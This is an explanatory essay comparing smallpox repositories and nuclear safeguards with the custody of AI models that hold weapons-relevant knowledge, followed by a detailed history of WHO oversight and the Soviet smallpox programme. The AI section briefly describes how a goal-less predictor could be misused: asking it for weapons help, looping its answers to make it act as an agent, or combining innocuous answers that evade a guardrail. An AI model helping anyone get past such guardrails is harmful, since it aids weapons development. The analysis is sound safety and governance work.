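# Smallpox and Nuclear Custody as Models for Guarding AI with Weapons-Relevant Knowledge

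## What is being guarded, and against whom

Variola virus, which causes smallpox, and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, could each kill vast numbers of people. The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees the only two laboratories permitted to hold live variola virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, on whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Both systems are custody regimes, meaning rules and institutions that determine who may hold a dangerous thing, how others check on the holder, and what the holder may do with it.

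Some AI models are a third, more recent candidate for custody because they answer scientific questions well enough that the answers might help a person make a weapon. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* links advances in AI's scientific abilities to a heightened threat of new biological weapons, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer article about the computer scientist who led the report. A guarded model is an AI model under a custody regime because of this risk. How much guarding it needs depends on its uplift, which is the ability a person gains from it beyond what books, search engines and colleagues already give.

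### The virus and the metal

Smallpox infects only people. *Killing a Killer* (McFadden, 2010) explains that monkeypox virus, a relative, lives in African rodents and can jump from them back into humans, but variola, the virus that causes smallpox, has no animal reservoir. Once vaccinators had broken every chain of human infection, the virus could no longer survive in the wild. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO certified eradication in 1980. The remaining virus was in laboratory freezers, and by 1983 all known stocks had gone to the two authorized repositories. In 2010, McFadden wrote that nobody yet knew whether live virus existed anywhere else.

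Fissile material, by contrast, is scarce because little of it occurs naturally in usable form. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines fissile isotopes as those that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split. Uranium-235 is one, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. An enrichment plant has to raise the share of uranium-235. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched when that share is 20% or more, and classes it as material that could go into an explosive without further enrichment. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it from the spent fuel.

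Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that no nuclear explosive works without fissile material. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, told Canadian parliamentarians that 90 per cent or more of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went into making the material, and the rest into designing and building the bomb (transcript on openparliament.ca). The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says that no non-state group could produce the material, and that getting enough highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in building an improvised device. It adds that a group that obtained the uranium might well find the expertise to build a crude bomb.

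Weapon-usable uranium and plutonium are the bottleneck in building a nuclear weapon, but there is a lot of both to guard, spread across many countries. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, roughly 1,240 of highly enriched uranium and 570 of separated plutonium. The National Academies count 22 countries with at least a kilogram, whereas variola, the smallpox virus, is held at two sites.

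### A model that only answers questions

Much of the alarm about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that plan and act to reach goals. An agent under guard might work against its guards. Considering a system with no goals shows what custody has to do even without that complication. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed design for such a system, the "Scientist AI".

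They first divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness, and argue that dangerous agency needs all three. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, cut the affordances to almost nothing and leave out the goals. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain a body of observations and weights each one by its plausibility. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. A medical researcher might enter the results of a small trial and ask how likely the drug is to work in a larger one. The machine keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same number. The system can also propose experiments for people to carry out, by estimating which would best distinguish between rival theories. A system like this, which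 answers questions or estimates probabilities without pursuing goals by acting in the world, is called a non-agentic model.

A year later Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the idea into mathematics. Their predictor Q should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a reasoner ought to assign after starting from prior beliefs P₀ and learning from a fixed dataset Dₙ:

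Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Two rules are supposed to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, text enters the dataset as a record that someone made a claim, and the predictor must explain that record but need not believe or imitate the claim. Second, training never rewards the predictor for anything that happens in the world after it gives an answer. The paper argues that, under these rules, the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. It gives reasons for thinking both quantities are small. The result is conditional, and the design is unfinished because the paper states what the text-labeling step must achieve but offers no complete algorithm for it.

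People can misuse an AI that has no goals of its own, just as they can misuse a chemistry handbook. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 proposal. A user could ask the Scientist AI for help with a biological weapon, an explosive or a propaganda campaign. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain aim would do next, carrying out the reply and feeding back the result. The user would then be supplying the goal and the ability to act that the designers took out. The AI's honesty doesn't prevent this misuse, since a well-calibrated predictor is more useful to a malicious user than an unreliable one.

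Their remedy is to use another copy of the same system as a guardrail. It estimates how likely a question or an answer is to lead to harm, and withholds the answer if that likelihood is above a set threshold. They do not claim that this is enough; legislation, regulation and treaties are also needed. The design is being developed by LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the formal safety case does not cover deliberate human misuse.

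A guarded model need not be a Scientist AI, and current general-purpose models are not. The example shows only that someone must still decide who may ask a system which questions, even if the system has no goals.

### Weights, questions, answers and data

"Guarding the model" could mean guarding any of several things, and they call for different locks.

The most obvious thing to guard is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. In the 2026 design, separate code around the predictor withholds dangerous answers. Bengio and colleagues call this code a scaffold. A thief who took only the predictor's weights would therefore have its knowledge without the scaffold.

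A custodian can also keep the model's weights in-house and control who may query it. The custodian decides who gets an account, how many questions each person may ask and on which subjects, and whether anyone reads the record afterwards. This control depends on knowing who is using the model and on whose behalf.

A custodian can also control answers, by allowing a question but withholding the reply. The 2026 paper uses separate symbols for what the predictor computes and what the system releases, which may be nothing. The custodian loses control of an answer once it is released, because a reader can copy it, pass it on or remember it. Several innocuous answers may also add up to one that the guardrail would have stopped.

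A developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues raised the related possibility, for general safety reasons, of using a powerful model to train narrow ones that know only one field of science. But the data also matter to anyone who wants to rebuild the model. The posterior in the 2026 paper depends only on the prior and the dataset, and with enough computation the predictor converges toward it. In theory, then, two laboratories with the same prior, the same data and ample computing power would get much the same answers, even if neither had seen the other's weights.

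### Four dangers

The oldest concern in nuclear safeguards is diversion, in which the lawful holder puts guarded material to a forbidden use. For states that have placed all their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA defines diversion as removal from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to find a bomb to establish it. Physical barriers don't prevent diversion, because the holder controls them. A government that holds variola for vaccine research could divert some of it to a weapons programme. A company or ministry could turn a guarded model to the same purpose without removing anything, just by asking it different questions. The IAEA uses a separate term, misuse, for similar nuclear cases, such as making undeclared plutonium in a reactor under safeguards. For a guarded model, "diversion" has to cover both removal and misuse.

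A thief has no right to the material and may be an outsider who breaks in or an insider who betrays the institution. Physical protection is the set of measures meant to stop theft, including guards, barriers and personnel checks. The National Academies rate consolidating material at fewer sites among the most effective measures, since each facility that gives up its material is one fewer target. With an AI model, a thief might take the weights or just a password. An employee who uses a valid account to ask the model a terrorist group's questions is also a thief in this sense, even though no file leaves the building. If the institution's director ordered the questions, it would be diversion instead of theft.

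Accidents can cause harm without an attacker. The last human case of smallpox came from a laboratory accident in Britain in 1978, a year after the disease had disappeared from nature. An AI guardrail could misclassify a question and let a harmful answer through. The 2026 safety case explicitly excludes isolated honest mistakes of this kind. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user might inadvertently turn a question-answering system into an agent.

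The remaining danger is independent re-creation, in which someone makes the thing afresh without going through the custodian. The difficulty varies enormously. Producing fissile material takes an industrial programme, which a state can manage but a terrorist group cannot, so one of the IAEA's stated objectives is to detect undeclared material and activities anywhere in a state, not only at declared sites. Viruses have become easier to re-create. Eckard Wimmer's laboratory built live poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and McFadden judged in 2010 that re-creating a poxvirus, a member of variola's family, would take only motivation and money. Another developer could re-create an AI model by training one of similar ability, which requires data, skill and computing power but no access to the original.

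### How each of them can go missing

Variola multiplies in the people it infects, so losing a trace of it may matter as much as losing the whole collection. A custodian can count the vials, but that count does not limit how much virus there could be next month.

Fissile material is more like money in a bank. The IAEA accounts for it largely by weight, and treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. Reactors consume fissile material, and safeguards on material can end once the agency determines that it has been consumed. The stock can also grow, but only through large plants. Separated civil plutonium rose by 51 tonnes in ten years, to 371 tonnes, according to figures the National Academies take from reports to the IAEA. The accounts are never exact, because operators can only estimate how much material is lodged in pipes and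 filters, but a theft of a few kilograms still reduces the stock by that amount.

Stealing a model's weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so no inventory would show a shortage. A log might show that someone made a copy, if the log is complete and the thief could not alter it. The model's answers are even harder to trace, because a person can memorize them.

Variola, plutonium and model weights do not divide quite so neatly into materials and information. Variola is already partly information, because scientists published its genome in 1993 and almost 50 sequences from different samples were on the open web by 2010. Knowledge alone, by contrast, does not produce plutonium. Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto enough hardware, which is bulky and draws power. A model's answer, unlike a live virus, cannot hurt anyone until a person with materials and skill acts on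 it.

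## How the WHO oversees the two smallpox repositories

In 1975, with smallpox nearly gone, nobody knew how many laboratories held variola virus. To count them, the WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched an index of medical papers for anyone who had published on the virus in recent decades. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the history that Frank Fenner and colleagues wrote for the WHO in 1988, records that 176 of 181 countries answered and 74 laboratories reported having stocks. A 75th laboratory, in Beijing, also had stocks, although China never replied.

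Most of these laboratories kept the virus for routine diagnosis. When a doctor sent in a sample from a suspicious rash, the staff needed a known specimen to compare it with. Directors who vaccinated their staff considered variola less dangerous than some of the other microbes they handled, and did not think to throw it out.

The WHO could not confiscate anything, so it asked. In May 1976 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the organization's member states, urged every laboratory that did not need variola to destroy it. The Assembly went further over the next two years, as Hammond (2011), in *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia*, recounts. In 1977 it endorsed keeping the virus only at WHO collaborating centres, which are laboratories that the organization designates for particular work. In 1978 it asked all other laboratories to destroy their stocks or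 hand them over. Adding up the continental figures in the 1988 history gives these totals, all but the first for the end of the year:

| | 1975 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories known to hold variola | 75 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Other counts differ slightly. Hammond, using WHO papers from the time, counts ten remaining laboratories in November 1978, while *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* (Arita and Breman, 1979) gives "at least 12". All of these counts relied on what laboratories declared.

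The laboratories most willing to give up their smallpox virus did so first, and the last few took more pressure. The Birmingham laboratory outbreak of 1978 frightened European directors, and in December 1979 the commission that certified eradication limited the stocks to at most four collaborating centres, each with adequate containment and periodic WHO inspection. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the same history, laboratories in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain and the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland sent their collections to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta.

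South Africa held out longest, resisting several years of requests to give up its smallpox virus. Its health officials feared that the country's political isolation would make it hard to diagnose a suspected case without their own virus. Keith Dumbell, a virologist who advised the WHO, gave them cloned fragments of variola DNA, which cannot replicate but could be used for diagnosis. The government accepted this substitute and destroyed its live virus in December 1983 while Dumbell watched.

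The two remaining smallpox collections were at the CDC and an institute in Moscow. The Russian collection is now at VECTOR, the State Research Centre of Virology and Biotechnology in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk.

The two repositories hold the only known stocks of variola virus, but there may be others. Several virologists told the WHO in good faith that they had no variola and later found some. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. Laboratories rarely empty their deep freezers completely, and the staff who remember what is in them retire. A government that wanted to keep the virus for weapons could have done so by not declaring it to the WHO. Fenner and colleagues acknowledged that secret stocks might exist, and they thought the danger from forgotten vials was small but "beyond the control of WHO or any other organization".

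### A proposal before the variola committee

The WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, a group of outside experts, has overseen all work with the live virus since 1999. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's members come from every WHO region, and it also oversees inspections of the two repositories, the sequencing of virus samples and the distribution of variola DNA.

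Nobody may work with live variola outside the two repositories, so every proposal comes through CDC or VECTOR, sometimes with a company as partner. One CDC project is on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to block viruses. Lewis (2023), then head of the WHO's smallpox secretariat, listed it among the approved work in *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling of Smallpox*. CDC was to screen antibodies, singly and in mixtures, for their ability to neutralize variola, and to evaluate the final products by 2021. The WHO later amended the project to let CDC test antibodies with a commercial partner.

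A scientific subcommittee reviews the proposal for a project of this kind, as WHO notes from the 2014 meeting show, and the full committee assesses it. The secretariat, the WHO's own staff, gives formal approval. The research team then reports at the committee's yearly meeting, where members recommend that the work continue, change or stop. The committee's report goes to the World Health Assembly each year. In 2018 the committee assessed ten proposals, all for continuing projects, and the secretariat approved them, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Director-General's report to that year's Assembly.

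The research must be essential for public health. Under the Assembly's 2007 resolution, this means that it must be "of public health benefit for humanity", in the words of the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024), and that any resulting vaccine, drug or diagnostic test must be available to the WHO's member states. An antibody treatment for smallpox easily meets that condition.

It is harder to decide whether the work needs live variola virus or could use a less dangerous relative. In 2018, committee members considered this separately for each type of product. Most saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already under way. They were split on diagnostic tests. Most thought developing antiviral drugs still required live virus, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which US regulators had approved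 that July as the first treatment for smallpox.

Approvals expire, but renewal is routine. Every proposal the subcommittee approved in 2013–2014 was a request to extend an existing approval. All ten projects in 2018 were continuing, and in 2021 the committee recommended carrying on with the approved projects and amending one. The overall research programme was scheduled for 2020–2022, with target dates for particular tasks, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the work, and Lewis's slides show it running into 2023. In those years, at least, the committee supervised a standing programme and seldom had to decide whether to start a new line of work.

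Third World Network's *Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016), a campaign brief, reports that the WHO committee turned down three American projects in 2014–15. The committee's own report did not describe the projects, and the campaigners learned about one of them from a documentary film. A refusal that outsiders cannot examine protects against one experiment, but it gives other scientists little idea of which experiments are off limits.

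A favourable opinion from the committee is not final either. According to WHO (2004), the committee in its early years passed its advice on genetic engineering and DNA to two other WHO bodies, one of which had the final say. Around that time the committee recommended letting both repositories insert a fluorescent marker gene into live variola to help test drugs. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the WHO had not yet approved the idea. The WHO's current rules forbid any genetic engineering of the virus.

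The committee's independence has limits. In 2021 the WHO made the members from CDC and VECTOR permanent representatives, so the two custodians always have seats on the body that oversees them. WHO (2022) lists five other members who declared that they worked for government agencies in their own countries. According to a WHO list of members, the chair is a scientist at Britain's defence research laboratory. Few people know much about handling variola, and most of them work for governments, so a committee without such ties might have little expertise. The current members serve in a personal capacity, which is a modest safeguard.

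### What the inspectors look at

The WHO began visiting laboratories that held variola in 1978. In 2007, the World Health Assembly passed resolution WHA60.1, which requires the WHO to inspect each repository every two years to ensure that storage and research meet "the highest requirements of biosafety and biosecurity". The WHO must also publish the inspection reports, after removing passages that are sensitive for scientific or security reasons.

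For the 2017 inspection of CDC, WHO sent a team of international experts to Atlanta for five days (WHO, 2018). They spent one full day on the physical facilities and much of the rest on manuals, logbooks, training records and interviews. Two of them entered the long-term storage area. Two people from VECTOR observed the inspection but left the room for the team's private discussions and the presentation of its results. This arrangement lets each custodian see that the other faces the same examination, which may matter more because one is American and the other Russian.

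The team organized its work around a European standard for laboratory safety, but did not certify CDC against it. Remarks on good practice, or on matters outside safety and security, count as "observations". Problems fall into three grades:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Priority 1 | An improvement is advisable |
| Priority 2 | A timely remedy is necessary |
| Priority 3 | Immediate corrective action is necessary |

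WHO inspectors gave CDC no Priority 3 findings in 2017. The Priority 2 findings concerned upkeep and paperwork, such as training records that trainers had not consistently signed off and certain backup filters still missing from the regular maintenance programme. A Priority 1 finding concerned the hand sanitizer in the isolation hospital, where CDC would treat an infected worker. The inspectors also asked for the protocol for checking the fumigation of the hospital's patient rooms but did not receive it, so they left the item open for the next visit. Later inspectors can count an unresolved finding against a laboratory when they set their priorities. The 2017 team concluded that the repository met international levels of biosafety and biosecurity, and asked CDC for an action plan within 30 days of receiving the report.

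The WHO's inspection team can grade a fault, publish it and look again two years later, but it cannot fine or close the laboratory. The WHO's report states that the inspection "places no responsibility on the WHO" and leaves safe storage to CDC.

Inspectors visit during annual maintenance, after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory, so that they can enter areas that are hard to reach while live virus is in use. Because the laboratory was shut down, the 2017 team saw nobody at work. To partly make up for this, the team chose archived security footage of a transfer of material and checked it against the written procedure.

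The team also looked at the storage areas and praised CDC's electronic inventory, but US federal regulators, not the team, verify that inventory each year. The inspection mainly tests whether variola could escape or be stolen. It is poorly suited to detecting diversion to weapons work like the Soviet Union's, because a clean, well-documented laboratory can still do prohibited work.

### The two-year rule and the calendar

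WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* gives the dates of every visit since 2009.

| CDC, Atlanta | VECTOR, Koltsovo |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | November–December 2009 |
| May 2012 | October 2012 |
| May 2015 | December 2014 |
| May 2017 | October 2016 |
| May 2019 | January–February 2019 |
| May 2022 | October 2023 |
| May 2024 | November 2025 |
| April–May 2026 | |

CDC has gone about three years between inspections on three occasions. VECTOR's early inspections were mostly about two years apart, but it then had none from February 2019 to October 2023, a gap of four years and eight months.

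The pandemic explains part of the delay. In November 2021, a WHO official told the variola committee that COVID-19 had forced the organization to reschedule both inspections, VECTOR's to December 2021 and CDC's to May 2022. The CDC inspection took place as planned, but VECTOR's was delayed another 22 months, which the explanation given in 2021 cannot explain. VECTOR went more than twice the permitted time without an international inspection and kept its authorization. When members of the WHO's Executive Board discussed the stocks before the 2024 Assembly, they asked the secretariat to ensure regular inspections, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing from the health activist network People's Health Movement.

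The WHO is also slow to publish its inspection reports. The report on the May 2017 inspection came out in April 2018, and the one on CDC's May 2022 inspection has a 2024 reference number in the WHO (2024) catalogue. Anyone relying on these reports might not learn of a fault until after the next inspection was due.

The most recent round of inspections put both laboratories back on schedule. Inspectors visited VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025 and CDC in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The WHO's list gives the dates of the VECTOR visit but not the findings. In its overview of the CDC visit, WHO (2026) reports sustained compliance with international standards and no issue that needed immediate correction. The inspectors did identify areas to strengthen and again requested an action plan.

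### Keep or destroy

The WHO still inspects stocks of smallpox virus that its advisers expected to be destroyed decades ago. In March 1986 its Committee on Orthopoxvirus Infections, which dealt with variola and its close relatives, concluded that no remaining research justified keeping live virus and that cloned DNA would be enough for diagnosis and for the archive. The committee recommended destroying all stocks, subject to approval by a further panel of experts.

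The Assembly agreed in 1996 that the virus should be destroyed, but has postponed its destruction ever since. In 1999 it reaffirmed the decision, but the repositories kept their virus and the new variola committee began supervising research with it. In 2007 the Assembly ordered a major review for 2010. In 2011, after the review, it reaffirmed the goal again but left the date to be agreed by consensus when crucial research results permitted. In 2016 delegates asked the committee to reassess research needs because it had become possible to build the virus from published information, and they scheduled further discussion for 2019. In 2024, on the committee's unanimous advice, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research on smallpox and on mpox, a related disease formerly called monkeypox. It plans to review that decision in 2029, or sooner if necessary.

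Those who favour destruction point out that live virus can escape from a laboratory, as it did in Birmingham. They argue that destroying the collections at CDC and VECTOR would permanently end the risk of an accident or theft there, which inspections cannot do. It would also make the rules easier to enforce, since any vial of variola found afterwards would be contraband.

By the committee's own account, there are also fewer scientific reasons to keep the virus. By 2021 regulators had approved two antiviral drugs against smallpox, tecovirimat and brincidofovir, and the committee noted that the research programme's objectives were being met. Russia licensed another antiviral and a new vaccine in 2022. Scientists can always propose another improvement, so if destroying the virus has to wait until the research is finished, it might never happen.

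Hammond also argues that the stocks are an international resource, because many countries gave up their virus at the Assembly's request and gave it to the WHO's collaborating centres, not to the American and Soviet governments. In his view, the Assembly may withdraw its permission to store the stocks in Atlanta and Koltsovo whenever it likes. He blames the repeated delays in destroying them on the two host countries, which refused to join a consensus on a date. His account of how the collections came together is well documented, but the Assembly has never tried to use the power he describes, and the host countries physically control the stocks.

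Supporters of keeping the variola virus argue that destroying the two known collections would not eliminate the threat of smallpox, because forgotten or secret stocks may exist and a skilled laboratory could recreate the virus. A WHO expert group concluded in 2015 that the risk of re-emergence had increased. If smallpox returned, doctors would need drugs and tests that work on variola, but there are no patients on whom to try them. Animals are poor substitutes because variola infects few laboratory species except under unusual conditions. Experiments with the live virus therefore provide the most direct evidence that a treatment would work. This research has already helped with mpox, which is making people ill now.

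Some scientists also object that destruction would lose knowledge about how the virus causes disease and set a precedent for deliberately eliminating an archived species. The virologist Wolfgang Joklik took this side in *The remaining smallpox virus stocks are too valuable to be destroyed*. Fenner and colleagues dismissed the worry about extinction. They pointed out that variola in nature lived only in sick people, and that conservationists presumably did not want to bring the disease back. They thought scientific need was the only criterion that mattered.

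The prospect of synthesizing variola has complicated both positions. It strengthens the case for good drugs, because a hostile group might one day make the virus. It also weakens the claim that destruction would be irreversible, since a government that urgently needed the virus for research could make it too. The remaining disagreement is over how much live virus would help in developing the next drug or test, and whether that benefit justifies the risk of keeping two collections. In 2018 the WHO asked the variola committee only whether essential research needed live virus. A panel that regularly hears from the researchers will usually find some research that does. The Assembly is responsible for weighing that need against the danger, and so far it has chosen to wait.

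### After the United States left

The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026, so one of the two repositories the WHO authorized is now in a non-member country.

The practical effect so far has been small. WHO inspectors arrived in Atlanta three months later, under the same 2007 resolution, and asked CDC for an action plan, as they had in 2017. In its overview, the WHO presents the visit as an ordinary part of the two-year cycle.

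The US withdrawal from the WHO has changed the politics of oversight. As a member, the United States could vote in the World Health Assembly and resist setting a date to destroy the virus. Unless it rejoins, it will have no vote when the Assembly reviews the question in 2029, but the review will concern virus held in an American government laboratory. The 2007 resolution also requires the repositories, including CDC's, to make the products of their research available to WHO member states, even though the United States is no longer one.

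Inspections have always depended on the host country's cooperation, which was easy to overlook while the United States was a WHO member. If the US government refused to admit inspectors, the World Health Assembly could withdraw CDC's authorization, but the vials would still be in Atlanta. On the two-year schedule, VECTOR's next inspection is due in November 2027 and CDC's in spring 2028.

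## The Soviet smallpox weapons programme in a repository state

The Soviet Union helped lead the campaign that ended smallpox, and for years it was also developing the disease as a weapon. It proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Assembly in 1958. During the campaign, the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow and the CDC were the WHO's two reference laboratories for smallpox. They became the last two repositories because they had the world's largest collections of variola virus, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*.

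### The Moscow collection and the work elsewhere

The Russian collection was fairly small. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) counted 120 samples from about 20 countries, compared with about 450 at CDC, and noted that the WHO had inventories of both. From the end of 1983, the Russian collection was the only variola that the WHO knew of in the Soviet Union.

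The Soviet military had its own virus well before then. Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme with Milton Leitenberg in 2012, divides it into two generations in a shorter paper, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). The first began in the late 1920s and used microbes found in nature. He lists variola among nine agents from that period and calls the smallpox weapon perhaps the most powerful of them. After the Second World War, an internal review found that the army's work adequately covered bacteria but not viruses, so the Ministry of Defence set up a virology institute near Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad).

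The second generation began around 1972 and relied on genetic engineering. Much of the research went to Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. CISSM (2013), a presentation on the 2012 history from a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, lists an institute for viral studies at Koltsovo, which later became VECTOR, among Biopreparat's sites. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover.

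Some of the pressure for this expansion came from scientists. Political interference had crippled Soviet genetics for a generation, and biologists who wanted to catch up with the West found that the armed forces would fund their work. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, supposedly said that the leadership would fund no one who offered ten drugs but would fully support anyone who offered one weapon. Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win over the leadership.

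### Two defectors and a series of visits

Western governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, but they did little about it for ten years. Then Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, dates the defection to late 1989, though Zilinskas puts it in March of that year. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, credits Pasechnik with finally getting the attention of senior politicians. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited American and British experts to see Biopreparat's sites.

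The two sides spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors saw four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to doing smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. According to Kelly, the officials could not properly explain the presence of smallpox there or the experiments on related viruses in a test chamber suited to weapons work.

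The Soviet Union's authorized stock was in Moscow at the time. If the technicians told the truth and were working with live virus, their institute was holding variola outside the two-repository system. The visitors could not determine whether it was, because sampling was disputed and they had no chance to review documents.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. That September Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected commercial secrets. The visitors were to give 24 hours' notice but sometimes gave more because of transport difficulties, usually by announcing a Monday visit on the Friday before.

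American and British teams visited four Russian sites under the agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Koltsovo and the military institute at Zagorsk were not among them. Site boundaries were a problem from the start, because two of the plants shared their grounds with other organizations that worried the visitors. The parties settled on a legal definition of each site, which kept the teams out of the buildings next door. Russia would open those buildings only if the visitors gave up other sites on their list.

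Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return. Its experts went to two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have exposed commercial secrets, but they alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry.

The process failed over the military laboratories. Russia refused to open them, and the presentation it finally gave on its past weapons work, in October 1994, fell far short of what Washington and London expected. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US secretary of state in April 1996, which went unanswered. Kelly blames Russia's refusals for much of the failure, but also blames the three governments' lack of resolve, since each had other business with the others that looked easier to settle.

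Meanwhile, a second defector, Ken Alibek, had supplied much of the missing information. Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew far more than Pasechnik about the organization as a whole. He had accompanied the Western visitors as part of the Soviet side in 1991, and he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived them.

### The authorized stock goes to Koltsovo

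In 1994 the Russian government moved the authorized collection from Moscow to VECTOR. The collection left Moscow because physical protection at the old institute was poor and people feared for the virus's security during the unrest that followed the Soviet collapse. But the Arms Control Association notes that Russia did not get the WHO's approval first. The encyclopedia entry *Smallpox* says the WHO inspected the new site in June 1995 and found it acceptable.

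Variola was now lawfully held at an institute where officials had been unable to explain its presence three years earlier. The move may have made the collection safer from theft, but it also meant that an inspector who found variola at Koltsovo could no longer treat it as a sign that anything was wrong.

### How strong the evidence is

There is no serious doubt that a large offensive programme existed. Yeltsin admitted it, two senior insiders described it independently, and visiting experts saw buildings and equipment that matched Pasechnik's account. CISSM (2019) describes Yeltsin's admission as the only time a superpower has acknowledged violating a post-war arms control treaty outright.

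The evidence that the programme included smallpox is also good, though less direct. Leitenberg and Zilinskas relied on interviews with Biopreparat employees, memoirs by weapons scientists and the work of Russian reporters. They had no military records because every Soviet document on the offensive programme remains classified. The officers who ran it have spoken only to deny it. Carus (2014), reviewing their 2012 history, calls it the most comprehensive account yet, but points out that one of its largest gaps is how the armed forces meant to use the weapons, about which Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned almost nothing. The book is therefore much better evidence that Soviet scientists developed variola as a weapon than it is of the size or readiness of an arsenal.

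Popular accounts depend heavily on Alibek for those details. He is the source of the tonnages of smallpox virus they quote, the claim reported in the newspaper Dawn that VECTOR tested a smallpox weapon in 1990, and the claim in an opinion article by Orent (2002) that the programme deliberately picked an especially lethal strain. Alibek was in a position to know a great deal, and Kelly found his information valuable. But Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about decisions at the top of the military, so Alibek's account of his own organization is more reliable than his account of the army's stocks.

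One of Alibek's best-known claims was that the Soviet Union had put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg told an audience in Washington that this was completely untrue, and that engineers had worked on the idea before the military dropped it. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes him as saying that "some of Alibek is right, some is not". Alibek's production figures for smallpox may be accurate, but no other source has confirmed them.

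Yeltsin said in 1992 that the Soviet programme had violated the treaty, and he ordered it to stop. But since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have maintained that it was purely defensive and broke no law. The Moscow Times' *Vector Laboratory Probes the Secrets of Smallpox* quotes VECTOR's deputy director, Netesov, dismissing talk of specially deadly smallpox strains as "fairy tales".

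The visitors in 1993 and 1994 saw large production halls in hardened buildings and space for lines to fill weapons, which the defensive explanation does not account for. That explanation is still worth considering, because vaccine and weapons laboratories handle the same microbes, and Soviet institutes often did both kinds of work. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence what became of the military side. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty over how much of the programme Russia dismantled.

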